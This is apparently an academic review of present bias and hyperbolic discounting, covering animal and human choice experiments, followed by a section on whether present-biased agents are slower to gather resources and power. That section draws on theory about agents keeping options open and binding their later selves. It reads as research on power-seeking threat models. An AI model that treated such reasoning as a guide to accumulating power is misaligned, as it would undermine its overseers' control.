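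Handling time, the time an animal takes to eat its food, can make even a short wait a mistake. In *Self-control* (2026), Suter, Radford and Houston apply their model to marmosets choosing between one portion of food now and three portions after a delay. The small reward takes about 8 seconds to eat and the large one about 18. Both choices yield the same amount of food per second when 3/(D + 18) = 1/8, where D is the delay in seconds, which gives a delay of 6 seconds. Including the energy the animal uses changes this figure by about a hundredth of a second. A marmoset that waits longer than 6 seconds gets less food per second than if it had taken the small reward, so Suter and colleagues object to treating longer waits as evidence of greater self-control.

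The main difficulty for the foraging explanation is that the measured curves are steeper than it predicts. In experiments with a pause of 40 seconds between trials, k would be at most 1/40 per second if animals counted the whole pause. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, cite a value of about 1 per second for pigeons, and found that starlings also ignored some of the time. Sutlief and colleagues suggest that animals and people give too little weight to time spent outside the option they are considering. Maximising food per unit of time therefore explains the shape of the curve, but its steepness has to come from an error or a rule of thumb. Such a rule might work well in the wild, where Fawcett and colleagues say animals rarely, if ever, face choices like those in the laboratory.

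### Forecasts that blur with distance

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, study an agent that is perfectly patient but cannot accurately predict how good a future reward will be. It imagines the reward and gets an estimate s, which is right on average but contains random error. The variance of this error is σ_ε² × t, so it grows in proportion to the delay. The agent also knows that rewards of this kind have an average value of μ and a variance of σ_u². It combines the two by moving its estimate towards the average:

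best guess = μ + D(t) × (s − μ), where D(t) = σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_ε²t) = 1/(1+αt).

Here α is σ_ε²/σ_u², the error variance for one period's delay divided by the variance of the rewards. If μ is zero, the agent's average guess is the true value multiplied by a hyperbolic discount function. An observer who knew the true values would think the agent cared less about later rewards.

With α = 1, the agent's average guesses for the two rewards are 8 and 10 on Monday, and 16 and 15 on Tuesday. Its forecasts vary at random, so its choices do too. If such rewards have a standard deviation of 10, the agent prefers the later 30 about 61 per cent of the time on Monday, but takes the earlier 16 about 58 per cent of the time on Tuesday. Gabaix and Laibson's formula implies that most agents would take the early reward once it was immediate, not every agent as they write, because the later reward is still uncertain.

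The agent would not give up any reward to remove the 16 from Tuesday's options. It expects to know more about both rewards by then, so it prefers to keep the choice open. An observer who knew that the later reward was worth 30 might want to bind the agent, but the agent does not know this on Monday.

Better forecasts make the agent look more patient, and with perfect forecasts it would not discount at all. If it imagines each reward four times with independent errors and averages the results, α falls from 1 to 1/4. The reward of 30 is then worth 24 on average from a day away, so the agent usually waits for it.

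The model also predicts that some rewards will seem better from a distance. Suppose events of a certain kind have an average value of 1 and α is 0.1. A reward of 1/2 looks more attractive the further away it is, because the agent's guess moves up towards the average. A loss of 1 that is ten periods away seems, on average, to be worth zero. An agent with a hyperbolic taste would give both events less weight the later they came, but would never prefer to postpone the small reward.

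The agent's apparent discounting is hyperbolic only if the error variance grows linearly with delay. If the variance grows more slowly, the apparent discount rate still falls with delay. The agent would appear to discount exponentially only if the variance grew exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider unrealistic.

### Telling a taste from a by-product

These explanations can predict the same choices on a single day, so to tell them apart an experimenter needs to see what the agent does later, what it will pay for and how it responds to information.

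| Source of the curve | Change of mind as rewards approach | Paying to be bound | Effect of better knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for the present, with sliding weights | Yes | Yes, if it foresees the change | Weights stay the same |
| Unknown hazard rate | No, if it learns from survival | No | Discounting becomes exponential, at the true hazard rate |
| Uncertain arrival time | Yes, and it gains by this | Only after learning that its urge to switch is a mistake | It learns when switching pays |
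| Maximising food per unit of time | No, if it counts the whole round | No, unless it foresees that its rule will fail | Steepness matches the true time between choices |
| Noisy forecasts | Often | No | Discounting shrinks and finally disappears |

An agent that gives up some reward to restrict its own choices provides better evidence of a taste for the present than one that only changes its mind. Refusing to do so is weaker evidence against such a taste, because a naive hyperbolic agent would refuse too. A naive agent and a patient one with poor forecasts may both abandon a plan to wait, but information about the rewards can help to tell them apart. A clearer picture of the later reward makes the patient agent discount it less, while the naive agent still gives it less weight because it is later.

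An agent that doubts whether rewards will arrive would also give something up for a guarantee that they will. On Monday, Sozou's agent values Wednesday's reward of 30 at 10 because it might never come. A guarantee would raise that value to the full 30, so the agent would give up as much as 20 to get one. An agent that is already certain of delivery, and values the reward at 10 only because it is two days away, would give up nothing for the guarantee. Doubt can therefore give an agent a reason to seek control over its surroundings, for example by guarding a food store, even when it has no reason to bind itself.

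## Whether choice experiments reveal a taste for the present

Psychologists and economists fitted hyperbolas to the choices of laboratory animals and people, and usually took the curve as a measure of how much the chooser dislikes waiting. Later experimenters kept the rewards the same and changed something else, such as what the animal knew about the time after its meal, to see whether the curve would change.

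### Pigeons and the slope test

The psychologist James Mazur introduced the standard test in 1987. A pigeon chooses repeatedly between a small amount of food after a fixed delay and a larger amount after an adjustable one. A program lengthens the adjustable delay when the bird mostly picks the larger amount and shortens it when the bird mostly avoids it, until the bird picks both options about equally often. The experimenter then changes the fixed delay and finds the new balance point.

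Suppose the large reward is m times the small one, the fixed delay is d and the adjusted delay is x. A hyperbolic agent values the two options equally when m/(1+kx) = 1/(1+kd), which gives

x = m × d + (m − 1)/k.

Each extra second before the small reward therefore balances m extra seconds before the large one, whereas for an exponential agent it balances exactly one, however large the rewards are. The table shows the difference when the large reward is three times the small one, with k = 1 per second and an exponential curve that agrees with the hyperbola in the first row.

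| Delay before the small reward | Balancing delay, hyperbolic | Balancing delay, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 17 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 32 seconds | 12 seconds |

In *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, Mazur and Biondi ran this test with one portion of food against two, one against three, and two against three. In both species the slope depended on the ratio of the portions, as it should if discounting is hyperbolic. The lines started at different heights for the two species, which suggests that rats discount four or five times more slowly than pigeons.

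Pigeons reverse their preferences as well. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, offered six pigeons a choice between about 2 seconds at a food hopper after D seconds and 4 seconds at the hopper after D + 4 seconds. With D close to zero, all six preferred the smaller meal. As D increased, every bird switched to the larger one at some value below 8 seconds. A hyperbolic discount curve with k = 1 predicts a switch at D = 3 seconds. When D returned to almost zero, four birds went back to the smaller meal and two stayed with the larger one.

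Every trial lasted 60 seconds whichever key the bird pecked, so choosing the small meal saved no time. A bird that maximised its food per hour would have taken the large meal at every delay. Doubt that the large meal would come is also an unlikely explanation. The experiment ran for 320 sessions of at least 40 trials, and a bird that learned from experience would have lost that doubt long before the end.

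These results still don't establish a taste for the present. Ainslie and Herrnstein compared choices from different weeks, so they never saw a bird change its mind about a meal it was already waiting for. The slope test can't distinguish a hyperbolic discounter from an animal that ranks options by food per unit of time, because both give the same straight line. Fixing the length of each trial was meant to rule out ranking by rate, but it works only if the animal knows the length is fixed.

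### The time after the meal

When all trials are equally long, a reward that comes early leaves a longer pause before the next trial. Suppose each trial lasts 6 seconds. A monkey can have 2 drops of juice after 1 second, followed by a 5-second pause, or 3 drops after 5 seconds, followed by a 1-second pause. The second option brings in 30 drops a minute and the first only 20.

A monkey that ignores the pauses will compare 2/1 = 2 drops per second with 3/5 = 0.6 and take the smaller reward. A monkey that knows the pause averages 3 seconds, but not that its length depends on the option, will compare 2/(1+3) = 0.5 with 3/(5+3) = 0.375 and make the same choice. To an experimenter, the second monkey looks like a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1/3, although it is trying to get as much juice as possible and doesn't care when the juice arrives.

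In *Explicit information reduces discounting behavior in monkeys*, Pearson, Hayden and Platt (2010) tested this explanation on two rhesus monkeys. Each option was a bar on a screen with a coloured stripe across it. The stripe's colour showed the amount of juice, and the length of the bar above the stripe showed the delay before the juice came. In the usual version of the task, the screen went blank once the juice came. In the other version, the length of the bar below the stripe showed the pause after the juice, and the bar kept shrinking until the trial ended.

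A reward lost half its value in about 2 to 5 seconds when the monkeys could not see the pause, and in about 10 to 20 seconds when they could. One monkey's share of the available juice rose from 89 to 96 per cent, and the other's from 92 to 93 per cent. The monkeys needed time to use the new information. While the two versions alternated within a session, the monkeys discounted about equally in both. Their discounting dropped sharply only when the experimenters began showing the pause in every trial, and it rose again when the experimenters stopped doing so.

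Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013) tested more directly what monkeys learn about the pause, in three experiments described in *Rationalizing Decision-Making* (Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler, 2014). The first compared the usual task with one in which the pauses switched at random between the two options. The monkeys behaved the same in both, so they had not learned which pause belonged to which reward.

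In the second experiment, the monkeys received the same small amount of extra juice at the end of either pause, and they chose the larger reward more often. Kacelnik and Bateson had suggested in 1996 that the arrival of a reward makes an animal connect it with what came before. If so, an animal would learn nothing from a pause that ends without a reward, but would count a pause that ends with juice as part of a delay.

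*Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* reports that the third experiment used the same pause after both rewards, with lengths from 0 to 10 seconds. The monkeys discounted less steeply when the pause was longer, as an animal maximising its juice per unit of time should. But the pause that best fit their choices was always shorter than the real one. A monkey that counts only 1 second of a 3-second pause will seem to discount three times as steeply as it should.

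Researchers disagree about why monkeys undercount the pause. Blanchard and colleagues attributed this to a biased sense of the pause's length. Namboodiri and colleagues doubt that this is the whole reason, because animals time intervals from milliseconds to minutes quite accurately in other tasks. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* proposes that an animal tracks time less precisely during the pause than before a reward, when it has more control over the outcome.

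### Leaving a patch of food

Ignoring what follows a meal may rarely hurt an animal in the wild. A foraging bird is usually already feeding in a patch and has to decide whether to stay or fly to the next one.

In 2001 the behavioural ecologists Stephens and Anderson gave captive blue jays the same payoffs in both forms. They suspected that the birds used one short-sighted rule for both decisions, comparing options by the amount of food each brings next divided by the time until it arrives. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to reach a patch, 2 pellets appear after 5 seconds there, and 2 more appear 10 seconds later.

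| | Take only the first 2 pellets | Wait until there are 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule applied to two separate options | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/15 = 0.27 |
| Rule applied to leaving or staying | 2/35 = 0.06 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| True pellets per second | 2/35 = 0.06 | 4/45 = 0.09 |

Faced with two separate options, the bird takes 2 pellets and loses food. In the patch, the same rule makes it stay, which is the better choice. This doesn't depend on the numbers. Let the patch give A1 pellets by time t1 and A2 in total by t2, with a travel time of τ. The rule favours staying when

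(A2 − A1)/(t2 − t1) > A1/(τ + t1),

and this rearranges to A2/(τ + t2) > A1/(τ + t1), the condition for a higher long-run rate. Leaving forces the bird to count the travel time, because that time now comes before its next food.

The jays behaved more or less as this account predicts, taking the small reward when they chose between two options and doing better in the patch. Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024), in *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, note that monkeys, rats and people, like jays, prefer the smaller, sooner reward in two-option tasks. But *Choice and context*, which describes two later experiments on blue jays, reports results that do not support the single rule. The difference between the two settings still needs explaining, because a fixed taste for early rewards should have produced similar impatience in both.

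Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four rhesus monkeys a mix of decisions about when to leave a patch and choices between two rewards. The monkeys were more patient in the patch task. Equations for the best time to leave a patch accurately predicted when they left without any fitted value for patience, while the value of k from the reward choices predicted it badly. A monkey that was unusually impatient in one task on a given day was no more likely to be impatient in the other that day.

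*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane et al., 2019) found, by contrast, that rats preferred immediate rewards by more than food per unit of time could explain in both kinds of task. One experiment gave eight rats a pause of either 3 or 12 seconds after each reward in a patch. With the longer pause, the rats left about 1.4 trials earlier, as they should when each reward takes more time. If they had underestimated the pause, they would also have overstayed by more when it was longer, but they overstayed by about the same amount with both pauses.

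The pause explains much of the monkeys' apparent impatience but may explain little of the rats'. Hayden concludes in *Time discounting and time preference in animals* that very little evidence links these choices to impulsiveness in any species. That seems too strong given the results from rats, though the patch experiments do show that k from one task can be a poor guide to choices in another.

### Money that shrinks without a delay

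With people, experimenters can remove the delay altogether. For *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) recruited 500 people online and asked them to value delayed payments, such as 50 dollars in 12 months. They also valued immediate payments reduced by a series of 4 per cent cuts, such as 50 dollars "shrunk 12 times". Half valued the delayed payments first.

A payment that shrinks by the same percentage with each cut has a correct value. Fifty dollars is worth $48 after one cut, about $31 after 12 and less than $2 after 84. Some participants were paid according to their answers, so mistakes could reduce their earnings. Nobody had to wait for the payment, and the constant rate matches exponential discounting exactly.

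People undervalued payments with a few cuts and greatly overvalued payments with many. When converted into yearly discount rates, their valuations show the hyperbolic pattern. For real delays, the yearly rate fell by 5.6 percentage points with each extra year of waiting. For shrunken payments, it fell by 4.8 points with every 12 extra cuts, or 86 per cent as fast. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the shrunken payments, they recovered the true δ of 0.96 but also found a β of 0.85, which would normally count as clear present bias.

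A similar slope in two tasks doesn't prove a common cause, since people could have hyperbolic time preferences and also be bad at working out repeated percentages. But people who gave low values to shrunken payments also tended to give low values to the matching delayed ones. The correlation was 0.34, about as high as the correlation between people's answers to the same questions about delayed money when asked several months apart.

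Enke and colleagues also asked 645 other people how sure they were of their valuations of delayed money, and repeated some questions. Participants expressed some doubt about 75 per cent of their decisions and gave different answers to 60 per cent of the repeated questions. Between delays of about one month and seven years, the yearly discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 in the doubtful decisions but only by a factor of 2 in the confident ones. In decisions with neither doubt nor inconsistency, the decline was a tenth as strong as in the rest. They infer that errors cause at least 90 per cent of the decline. That estimate may be too high if people who are confident about money also have steadier tastes, although the link between doubt and the decline also appears within individuals.

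Their remaining manipulation made the questions harder. For 302 people, they wrote either the payments or the dates as arithmetic problems, with a 25-second limit. Average doubt rose from 22 to 35 per cent, and the answers became more hyperbolic.

Most of the questions about delayed money involved hypothetical payments, which allowed delays of up to seven years. To check the pattern with real rewards, Enke and colleagues gave another 500 people the chance to win food-delivery vouchers. The vouchers appeared in people's accounts within hours but could be used only during a later week, so a longer wait added little doubt about delivery. Again, the decisions people felt unsure about were more hyperbolic.

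One effect did not come from mistakes. The experimenters delayed both payments by the same few months, keeping the gap between them fixed. The yearly discount rate fell by 4.2 points for delayed money in the main experiment and by 4.1 for the vouchers, but rose by 3.8 for shrunken payments. The effect was no larger among uncertain participants than among confident ones. This is a plausible sign of real present bias, though a much smaller bias than the shape of the whole curve would suggest.

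Gabaix and Laibson's patient agent makes less precise forecasts about more distant events. That imprecision can't explain why people misjudge the shrunken payments in these experiments, which involve no delay. Enke and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of combining several numbers into one value, which is harder when the wait is longer.

### Food and effort

Another reason money is a doubtful test of present bias is that a person with savings can eat the same dinner tonight whether a payment comes today or next month. Economists who believe in present bias therefore prefer to study rewards that people consume immediately, or unpleasant work that they must do on a particular day.

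Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, combined the results of 86 studies. For money, they estimate β at 0.938 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting. For other rewards, they estimate it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and find no sign of selective reporting. They also report that present bias for effort is stronger than for money and weaker than for real consumption.

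Over a delay so short that δ is almost 1, a person with a β of 0.938 will abandon a plan to wait only if the early reward is worth between 94 and 100 per cent of the later one. With a β of 0.75, the range is 75 to 100 per cent, which means the person could reverse far more choices.

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examines a narrower set of experiments, in which people divide a budget between two dates instead of choosing one. Across 220 estimates from 28 articles, it found present bias on average, and the type of reward explained more of the variation than anything else. But correcting for selective reporting weakened the difference between money and other rewards, so that difference is less secure than the larger analysis suggests. In the studies of money, the estimates also depended on how long participants waited for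 the supposedly immediate payment.

Cheung and others (2020) tested the same people with both money and food, and found less of a gap between the two. Their subjects, 697 teenagers from low-income families at Chinese high schools, showed strong present bias for both, though a student's bias for one correlated only moderately with their bias for the other. The choices about money predicted the students' behaviour outside the experiment better than the choices about food did. This counts against dismissing choices about money as uninformative, though a tendency to make mistakes could affect both those choices and how people behave outside a laboratory.

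Defenders of present bias can point out that working out the effect of a delay is no harder for a snack than for its price in cash. If mistakes were the whole explanation, β should be about the same for both. Enke and colleagues accept that their results concern money, and the published version of *Complexity and Time* (2025) states its hypothesis in terms of discount rates "over money". But they argue that choices about consumption require people to combine just as many pieces of information, so errors could inflate estimates from those choices too.

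Correcting for mistakes might raise the estimate of β for food and effort from 0.75 to roughly 0.88. This assumes that mistakes lowered β in those studies by the same proportion as with the shrunken payments, where mistakes alone produced a β of 0.85. The proportion could easily differ, since the 86 studies used many methods, some less prone to this error. For money, the estimate of 0.938 is already closer to 1 than the 0.85 produced by mistakes alone.

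The better effort experiments avoid much of the problem by observing the same decision twice. People choose in advance how much tedious work to do on a later date, then choose again when the date arrives. Misjudging the length of a delay affects this comparison less, because the gap between the work dates stays the same. If people choose less work for that day the second time, this is stronger evidence of present bias than any curve fitted to choices from a single day, although they might also have learned in the meantime how tiring the work is.

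### What a good fit can identify

Even choosing the right formula is difficult. In *A comparison of four models of delay discounting in humans*, McKerchar, Green and colleagues (2009) compared an exponential curve, a plain hyperbola and two hyperbolas with an extra parameter. The last two each accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the group's average choices, so the researchers could not choose between them on fit alone. In *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices*, exponential and hyperbolic curves both closely fitted the choices of three monkeys, and the exponential curve fitted slightly better in 85 per cent of cases.

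Mazur's slope test separates the two formulas more sharply, but an agent without a hyperbolic taste can still produce the hyperbolic result. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* describes a simulated learner made of many smaller learners that each discount exponentially at their own rate. In runs of 300 trials, the experimenters searched for the delay at which the learner chose two rewards equally often. The slope equaled the ratio of the rewards, as it does for pigeons. If the smaller learners' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their exponential curves average to a hyperbola, as the curves for different hazard rates did for Sozou's agent.

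A fitted k may therefore reflect a dislike of waiting, the length of the pause that an animal takes into account, or, in Namboodiri and colleagues' theory, the stretch of past experience over which an animal tries to maximise its reward rate. Which of these it reflects affects how we would expect the animal to choose if the pause or the surroundings changed.

The experiments allow rough estimates of how much each explanation contributes. When Pearson and colleagues showed their two monkeys the pause, rewards took four or five times as long to lose half their value, so discounting became about three quarters less steep. The remaining quarter could reflect a taste for early juice, or the monkeys may still have undercounted the pause. For people choosing between sums of money, valuation errors probably account for most of the decline in discount rates, perhaps as much as the 86 to 90 per cent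 that Enke and colleagues calculate. Doubt about delivery adds little in either case, because the monkeys' juice arrived reliably and the shrunken payments involved no delay, but it could matter much more outside a laboratory.

No one has run the equivalent of the shrunken-payment experiment for food or effort, so it is still unknown how much of the present bias in those choices comes from a taste for the present. A β between 0.75 and 0.9 would fit the evidence so far.

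## Whether present bias slows the pursuit of resources and power

Gaining a resource usually takes work now and brings benefits later. A present-biased agent gives full weight to the work but less weight to the benefits, so it may be slow to gather resources even when it values them highly. The delay depends on how much the agent loses by waiting and whether it foresees its own later choices.

### Putting off a worthwhile gain

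Suppose an agent loses 10 in the period when it works to gain a resource and receives a benefit of 100 later. Each period of delay reduces its later income by 6. The agent discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so it gives half weight to everything after the present.

| When the agent acts | Value today | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Now | −10 + 100/2 | 40 |
| Next period | (−10 + 100 − 6)/2 | 42 |
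| In two periods | (−10 + 100 − 12)/2 | 39 |

A steady discounter with δ = 1 values acting now at 90 and acting next period at 84, so it acts at once. A naive present-biased agent always plans to act next period and so postpones the work forever, like the agent that kept putting off rewriting itself. After 15 periods it has lost 90, all it could have gained by acting at the start. A sophisticated agent prefers acting now to waiting two periods, so it waits only if it expects its next self to act. It therefore waits at most one period, unless its selves choose at random.

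Waiting one period lowers the weight on the cost from 1 to β, but it also brings a loss that the agent weights by β. If the cost is c and the loss per period is L, a naive agent puts off the work forever whenever

(1 − β) × c > β × L.

The benefit of 100 does not appear in this condition. The benefit only has to be large enough to make the resource worth gaining, and raising it to 1,000 would not make the agent act sooner unless the agent also lost more by waiting. Present bias is therefore most likely to block a gain that is valuable in total but loses little value if the agent waits one more period. If a resource would yield a large income every period, each delay forfeits some of that income, and even a naive agent may act at once.

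An agent with β = 0.75 procrastinates only if delaying by one period loses less than a third of the cost. With β = 0.9, the limit is a ninth. Neither agent would put off the work in the example. But suppose the loss of 6 is for a whole week's delay, the agent reconsiders every day, and "the present" means only the current day. A day's delay then loses less than 1, so a naive agent with β = 0.9 never acts.

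Even a partly naive agent can delay forever. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, study people who know they will be biased but underestimate by how much. In the example, an agent with β = 1/2 that expects its later selves to have a β above 0.625 believes the next self will act at once, so it waits forever. If it expects a β of 0.6, it acts now or next period. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that any underestimate of the bias, however small, leads to endless delay in some situation. In practice, they expect deadlines or experience to end the delay eventually, though they doubt that people learn from experience quickly or apply the lesson to other tasks.

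A better opportunity can also stop an agent from taking a good one. Suppose that a smaller resource costs 4, brings 60 later and loses 6 for each period of delay. The present-biased agent values taking it now at 26 and taking it next period at 25, so it takes the resource at once if nothing else is available. If the resource worth 100 is also available, the agent plans to take that one next period, because it values that plan at 42. A naive agent keeps postponing and ends up with neither. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that people may procrastinate more over important goals than over unimportant ones, because important goals lead to more ambitious plans.

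When a resource brings benefits at once and its costs come later, present bias makes an agent more willing to pursue it. An agent with β = 1/2 will accept 10 now at a cost of 15 later, a trade that a steady discounter with δ = 1 refuses. It may also borrow heavily or sell an asset before it has grown. In their earlier article, O'Donoghue and Rabin found that a small present bias can severely harm only naive people when the costs are immediate, and only sophisticated people when the rewards are immediate.

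### Open options when preferences change

Turner and colleagues argue that most goals favour keeping options open. Their argument, which relies on swapping the rewards of matching states, should work with any discount weights as long as the agent keeps to its plan. Their theorems do not cover agents whose preferences change, so extending the argument to such agents requires new reasoning.

A naive agent chooses its first step as if it would keep to its plan, so the swap still works for that step. The swap also works for the first step of an agent that can bind its later selves, and this agent carries out the rest of its plan too.

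A sophisticated agent that cannot bind itself has to consider what its later selves will do with extra options. Suppose it must go left or right today. Each side has two sites, and starting tomorrow the agent will spend one day at one site and then two days at the other. The order is fixed on the left, but on the right the agent chooses it on arrival. Going right therefore offers a copy of the left-hand schedule and one other schedule.

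Let β be 1/3 and δ be 1. Today's self gives all three days the same weight, so it wants to spend two of them at the better site. If the sites on the right yield rewards of 4 and 1 a day, it wants the order 1, 4, 4. Tomorrow's self values that order at 1 + 8/3 = 3.67 and the order 4, 1, 1 at 4 + 2/3 = 4.67, so it goes to the better site first. The two selves would disagree in this way for any two unequal rewards.

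There are 24 ways to assign daily rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four sites. The table shows how many of them make each side the better choice for today's self.

| Agent | Left, with a set order | Right, with a choice of order |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, or able to bind itself | 10 | 14 |
| Sophisticated and unable to bind itself | 14 | 10 |

For the sophisticated agent, the swapping argument works in reverse. If an assignment of rewards makes the right better, swapping the two sides' rewards makes the left better. After the swap, the left has the right's old rewards, in an order that today's self likes at least as much as the order tomorrow's self would have chosen. The right has the left's old rewards, in the order today's self likes least. So whatever the four rewards are, the side with fewer options is better in at least as many assignments as the side with more.

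The example refutes the broad idea that, for every kind of foresighted agent, most goals favour keeping options open. It is consistent with Turner and colleagues' theorems, which assume that the agent's available moves depend only on its current state, because here they also depend on the states it has already visited.

It also takes a strong bias. With a β above 1/2, tomorrow's self would choose the order that today's self wants. More generally, the two selves disagree only if the second stay is longer than the first but less than 1/β times as long. That is less than a third longer for β = 0.75, and less than a ninth longer for β = 0.9. An agent with a mild bias would still usually gain from extra options.

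As in the three-step game between successive selves, the extra option makes the agent worse off only because none of its selves can commit to not using it. If the sophisticated agent could bind tomorrow's self, it would choose like the agents in the first row. Some agents may therefore have reason to secure a way to bind their later selves before they seek other kinds of power.

The naive agent goes right for most assignments, but it does not get what it expected there. Likewise, the procrastinator in the first example keeps the opportunity open forever but never gains the resource. So when an agent's preferences change, its tendency to keep options open is weaker evidence that its power is growing.

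### How much a present-biased planner can lose

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a project as a network in which each node is a stage of progress and each link is a step that requires some effort. At each node, a naive agent counts the effort of its next step in full and multiplies the effort of all later steps by β. It picks the route that seems to require the least effort, takes one step and then reconsiders.

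In one of their examples, an agent with β = 1/2 can reach its goal by three routes.

| Costs of the three steps | True total | Total as weighted at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The agent sets out on the second route. The third route has the same first step, so the agent can still switch after that step, which costs 8. Finishing as planned now seems to cost 8 + 4 = 12, while the third route seems to cost 2 + 8 = 10, so the agent switches. It ends up on the route with the highest total cost, 26, which it did not prefer at the start.

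The agent can lose far more if the job takes more effort each time it waits. Suppose that finishing takes 1 unit of effort today and 1.9 times as much after each period of delay. With β = 1/2, waiting one period always seems slightly better, because the agent gives later effort half weight, and half of 1.9 is 0.95. After ten delays the job takes 613 units. With β = 0.9, the effort can grow by 10 per cent a period without prompting the agent to act, and after 50 delays the job takes 117 times the original effort.

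This is compatible with Lattimore and Hutter's proof that a nearly consistent agent loses little, because the proof assumes that rewards are limited and that the future eventually becomes negligible. In Kleinberg and Oren's network, costs can grow without limit, and they keep their weight however distant they are. A slight bias is therefore dangerous mainly when delay multiplies the stakes, as it might if a rival's lead compounds.

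Kleinberg and Oren also prove that if the agent's cost relative to the best route grows exponentially with the size of the network, the network must contain a long series of nodes at which the agent could either finish or wait. This series may appear only after one merges neighbouring nodes and removes some links. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) confirmed their conjecture that this structure is the worst case.

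A naive agent may also do part of a project and then give it up. Suppose that two steps take 1 and 4 units of effort, and completing both brings a reward worth 7 units. With β = 1/2, the project seems at the start to take 1 + 2 = 3 units of effort for a reward worth 3.5, so the agent begins. The last step then takes 4 units for a reward still worth 3.5, so the agent stops, and its effort on the first step is wasted. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) describes the same behaviour in people.

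An overseer can sometimes help by removing an option. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a student with β = 1/2 has three weeks to complete two projects for a reward of 16. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with two. After an idle first week, doing one project in each remaining week seems to take 4 + 4/2 = 6 units, while leaving both to the last week seems to take 1 + 9/2 = 5.5. The student therefore waits, but in the last week the work takes 9 units and the reward seems worth only 8, so the student drops out. A deadline for one project at the end of the second week prevents this. But *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* proves that finding which options to remove is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

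### Foresight when spending and when collecting

A sophisticated planner's possible loss is much smaller when it aims to minimize cost. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) prove that such a planner's total cost is at most 1/β times that of the best route, however large the network, so it is at most double when β = 1/2.

Their proof works backwards from the goal. Suppose the limit holds from every node the agent could reach next. If the agent took the first step of the lowest-cost route, its later selves would incur at most 1/β times the lowest possible remaining cost. The agent knows this, and it takes a different step only if that step seems no worse when it multiplies the immediate cost by 1/β. Its total cost is therefore also at most 1/β times the lowest possible total.

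This guarantee holds only if the agent does not underestimate its bias, because an agent that does can lose as much as a naive one. If the agent overestimates its bias, its loss still has a limit, based on the β it believes it has.

When the aim is to collect rewards, the ranking reverses. Suppose an asset is worth 1 now and grows to 1.9, 3.61, 6.86 and 13.03 over the next four periods, and the agent can cash it in only once. With β = 1/2, the fourth self would take 6.86, because it values the final 13.03 at only 6.5. The third self foresees this and would take 3.61, because it values the 6.86 at only 3.43. By the same reasoning, the second self would take 1.9 and the first self takes 1, so the sophisticated agent cashes in immediately.

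A naive agent expects to hold out for 13.03, but in the fourth period it changes its mind and takes 6.86. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always collects at least a share β of the best possible reward, while a sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small share. Knowing its own bias can therefore keep an agent from accumulating anything when an asset grows in value.

If the agent could not cash in at the fourth period, every earlier self would expect to get 13.03 by waiting, and so would wait. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in any such network, removing a small share of the steps can make the shortfall grow only as a power of the number of nodes instead of exponentially. A sophisticated agent may therefore be slow to gain power while it cannot bind itself, and much more successful once it can.

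A larger prize also doesn't always make a sophisticated agent try harder. Suppose an agent with β = 1/2 can start a project at a cost of 3. The next self can either finish it immediately for another 3 or take a free step that leaves a final cost of 5. Each self goes ahead when indifferent.

| Reward | What the later selves would do | Cost and reward as weighted at the start | Does the agent start? |
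|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Finish at once, because the last self would refuse to pay 5 | 3 + 3/2 = 4.5 against 4.5 | Yes |
| 10 | Take the free step, then pay 5 | 3 + 5/2 = 5.5 against 5 | No |
| 11 | Take the free step, then pay 5 | 3 + 5/2 = 5.5 against 5.5 | Yes |

Raising the reward from 9 to 10 makes the last self willing to bear the cost, so the middle self has a reason to postpone. The first self foresees the extra cost of this delay and never begins.

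These limits describe worst cases. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how present-biased agents would do in a typical network, so the results show where present bias can be ruinous but not how often it is.

### The household that ends up with the capital

Most wealth grows through saving, which an agent can do a little at a time without a large cost at the start. In 1928, Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, showed that such an economy settles into this division in the long run.

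In Becker's model, households live forever, earn wages and discount exponentially at different constant rates. A household keeps its capital steady only if its discount factor δ and the interest rate r satisfy δ(1 + r) = 1. This requires an interest rate of 4.2 per cent for a household with δ = 0.96 and 5.3 per cent for one with δ = 0.95. As capital builds up, each further unit produces less, so the interest rate falls until even the most patient household stops adding to its savings. If that household has δ = 0.96, the rate settles at 4.2 per cent, and the household with δ = 0.95 spends its capital until none is left and it lives on its wages. Even a tiny gap in patience has this effect, because only the ranking of the households' patience affects who owns the capital in the end.

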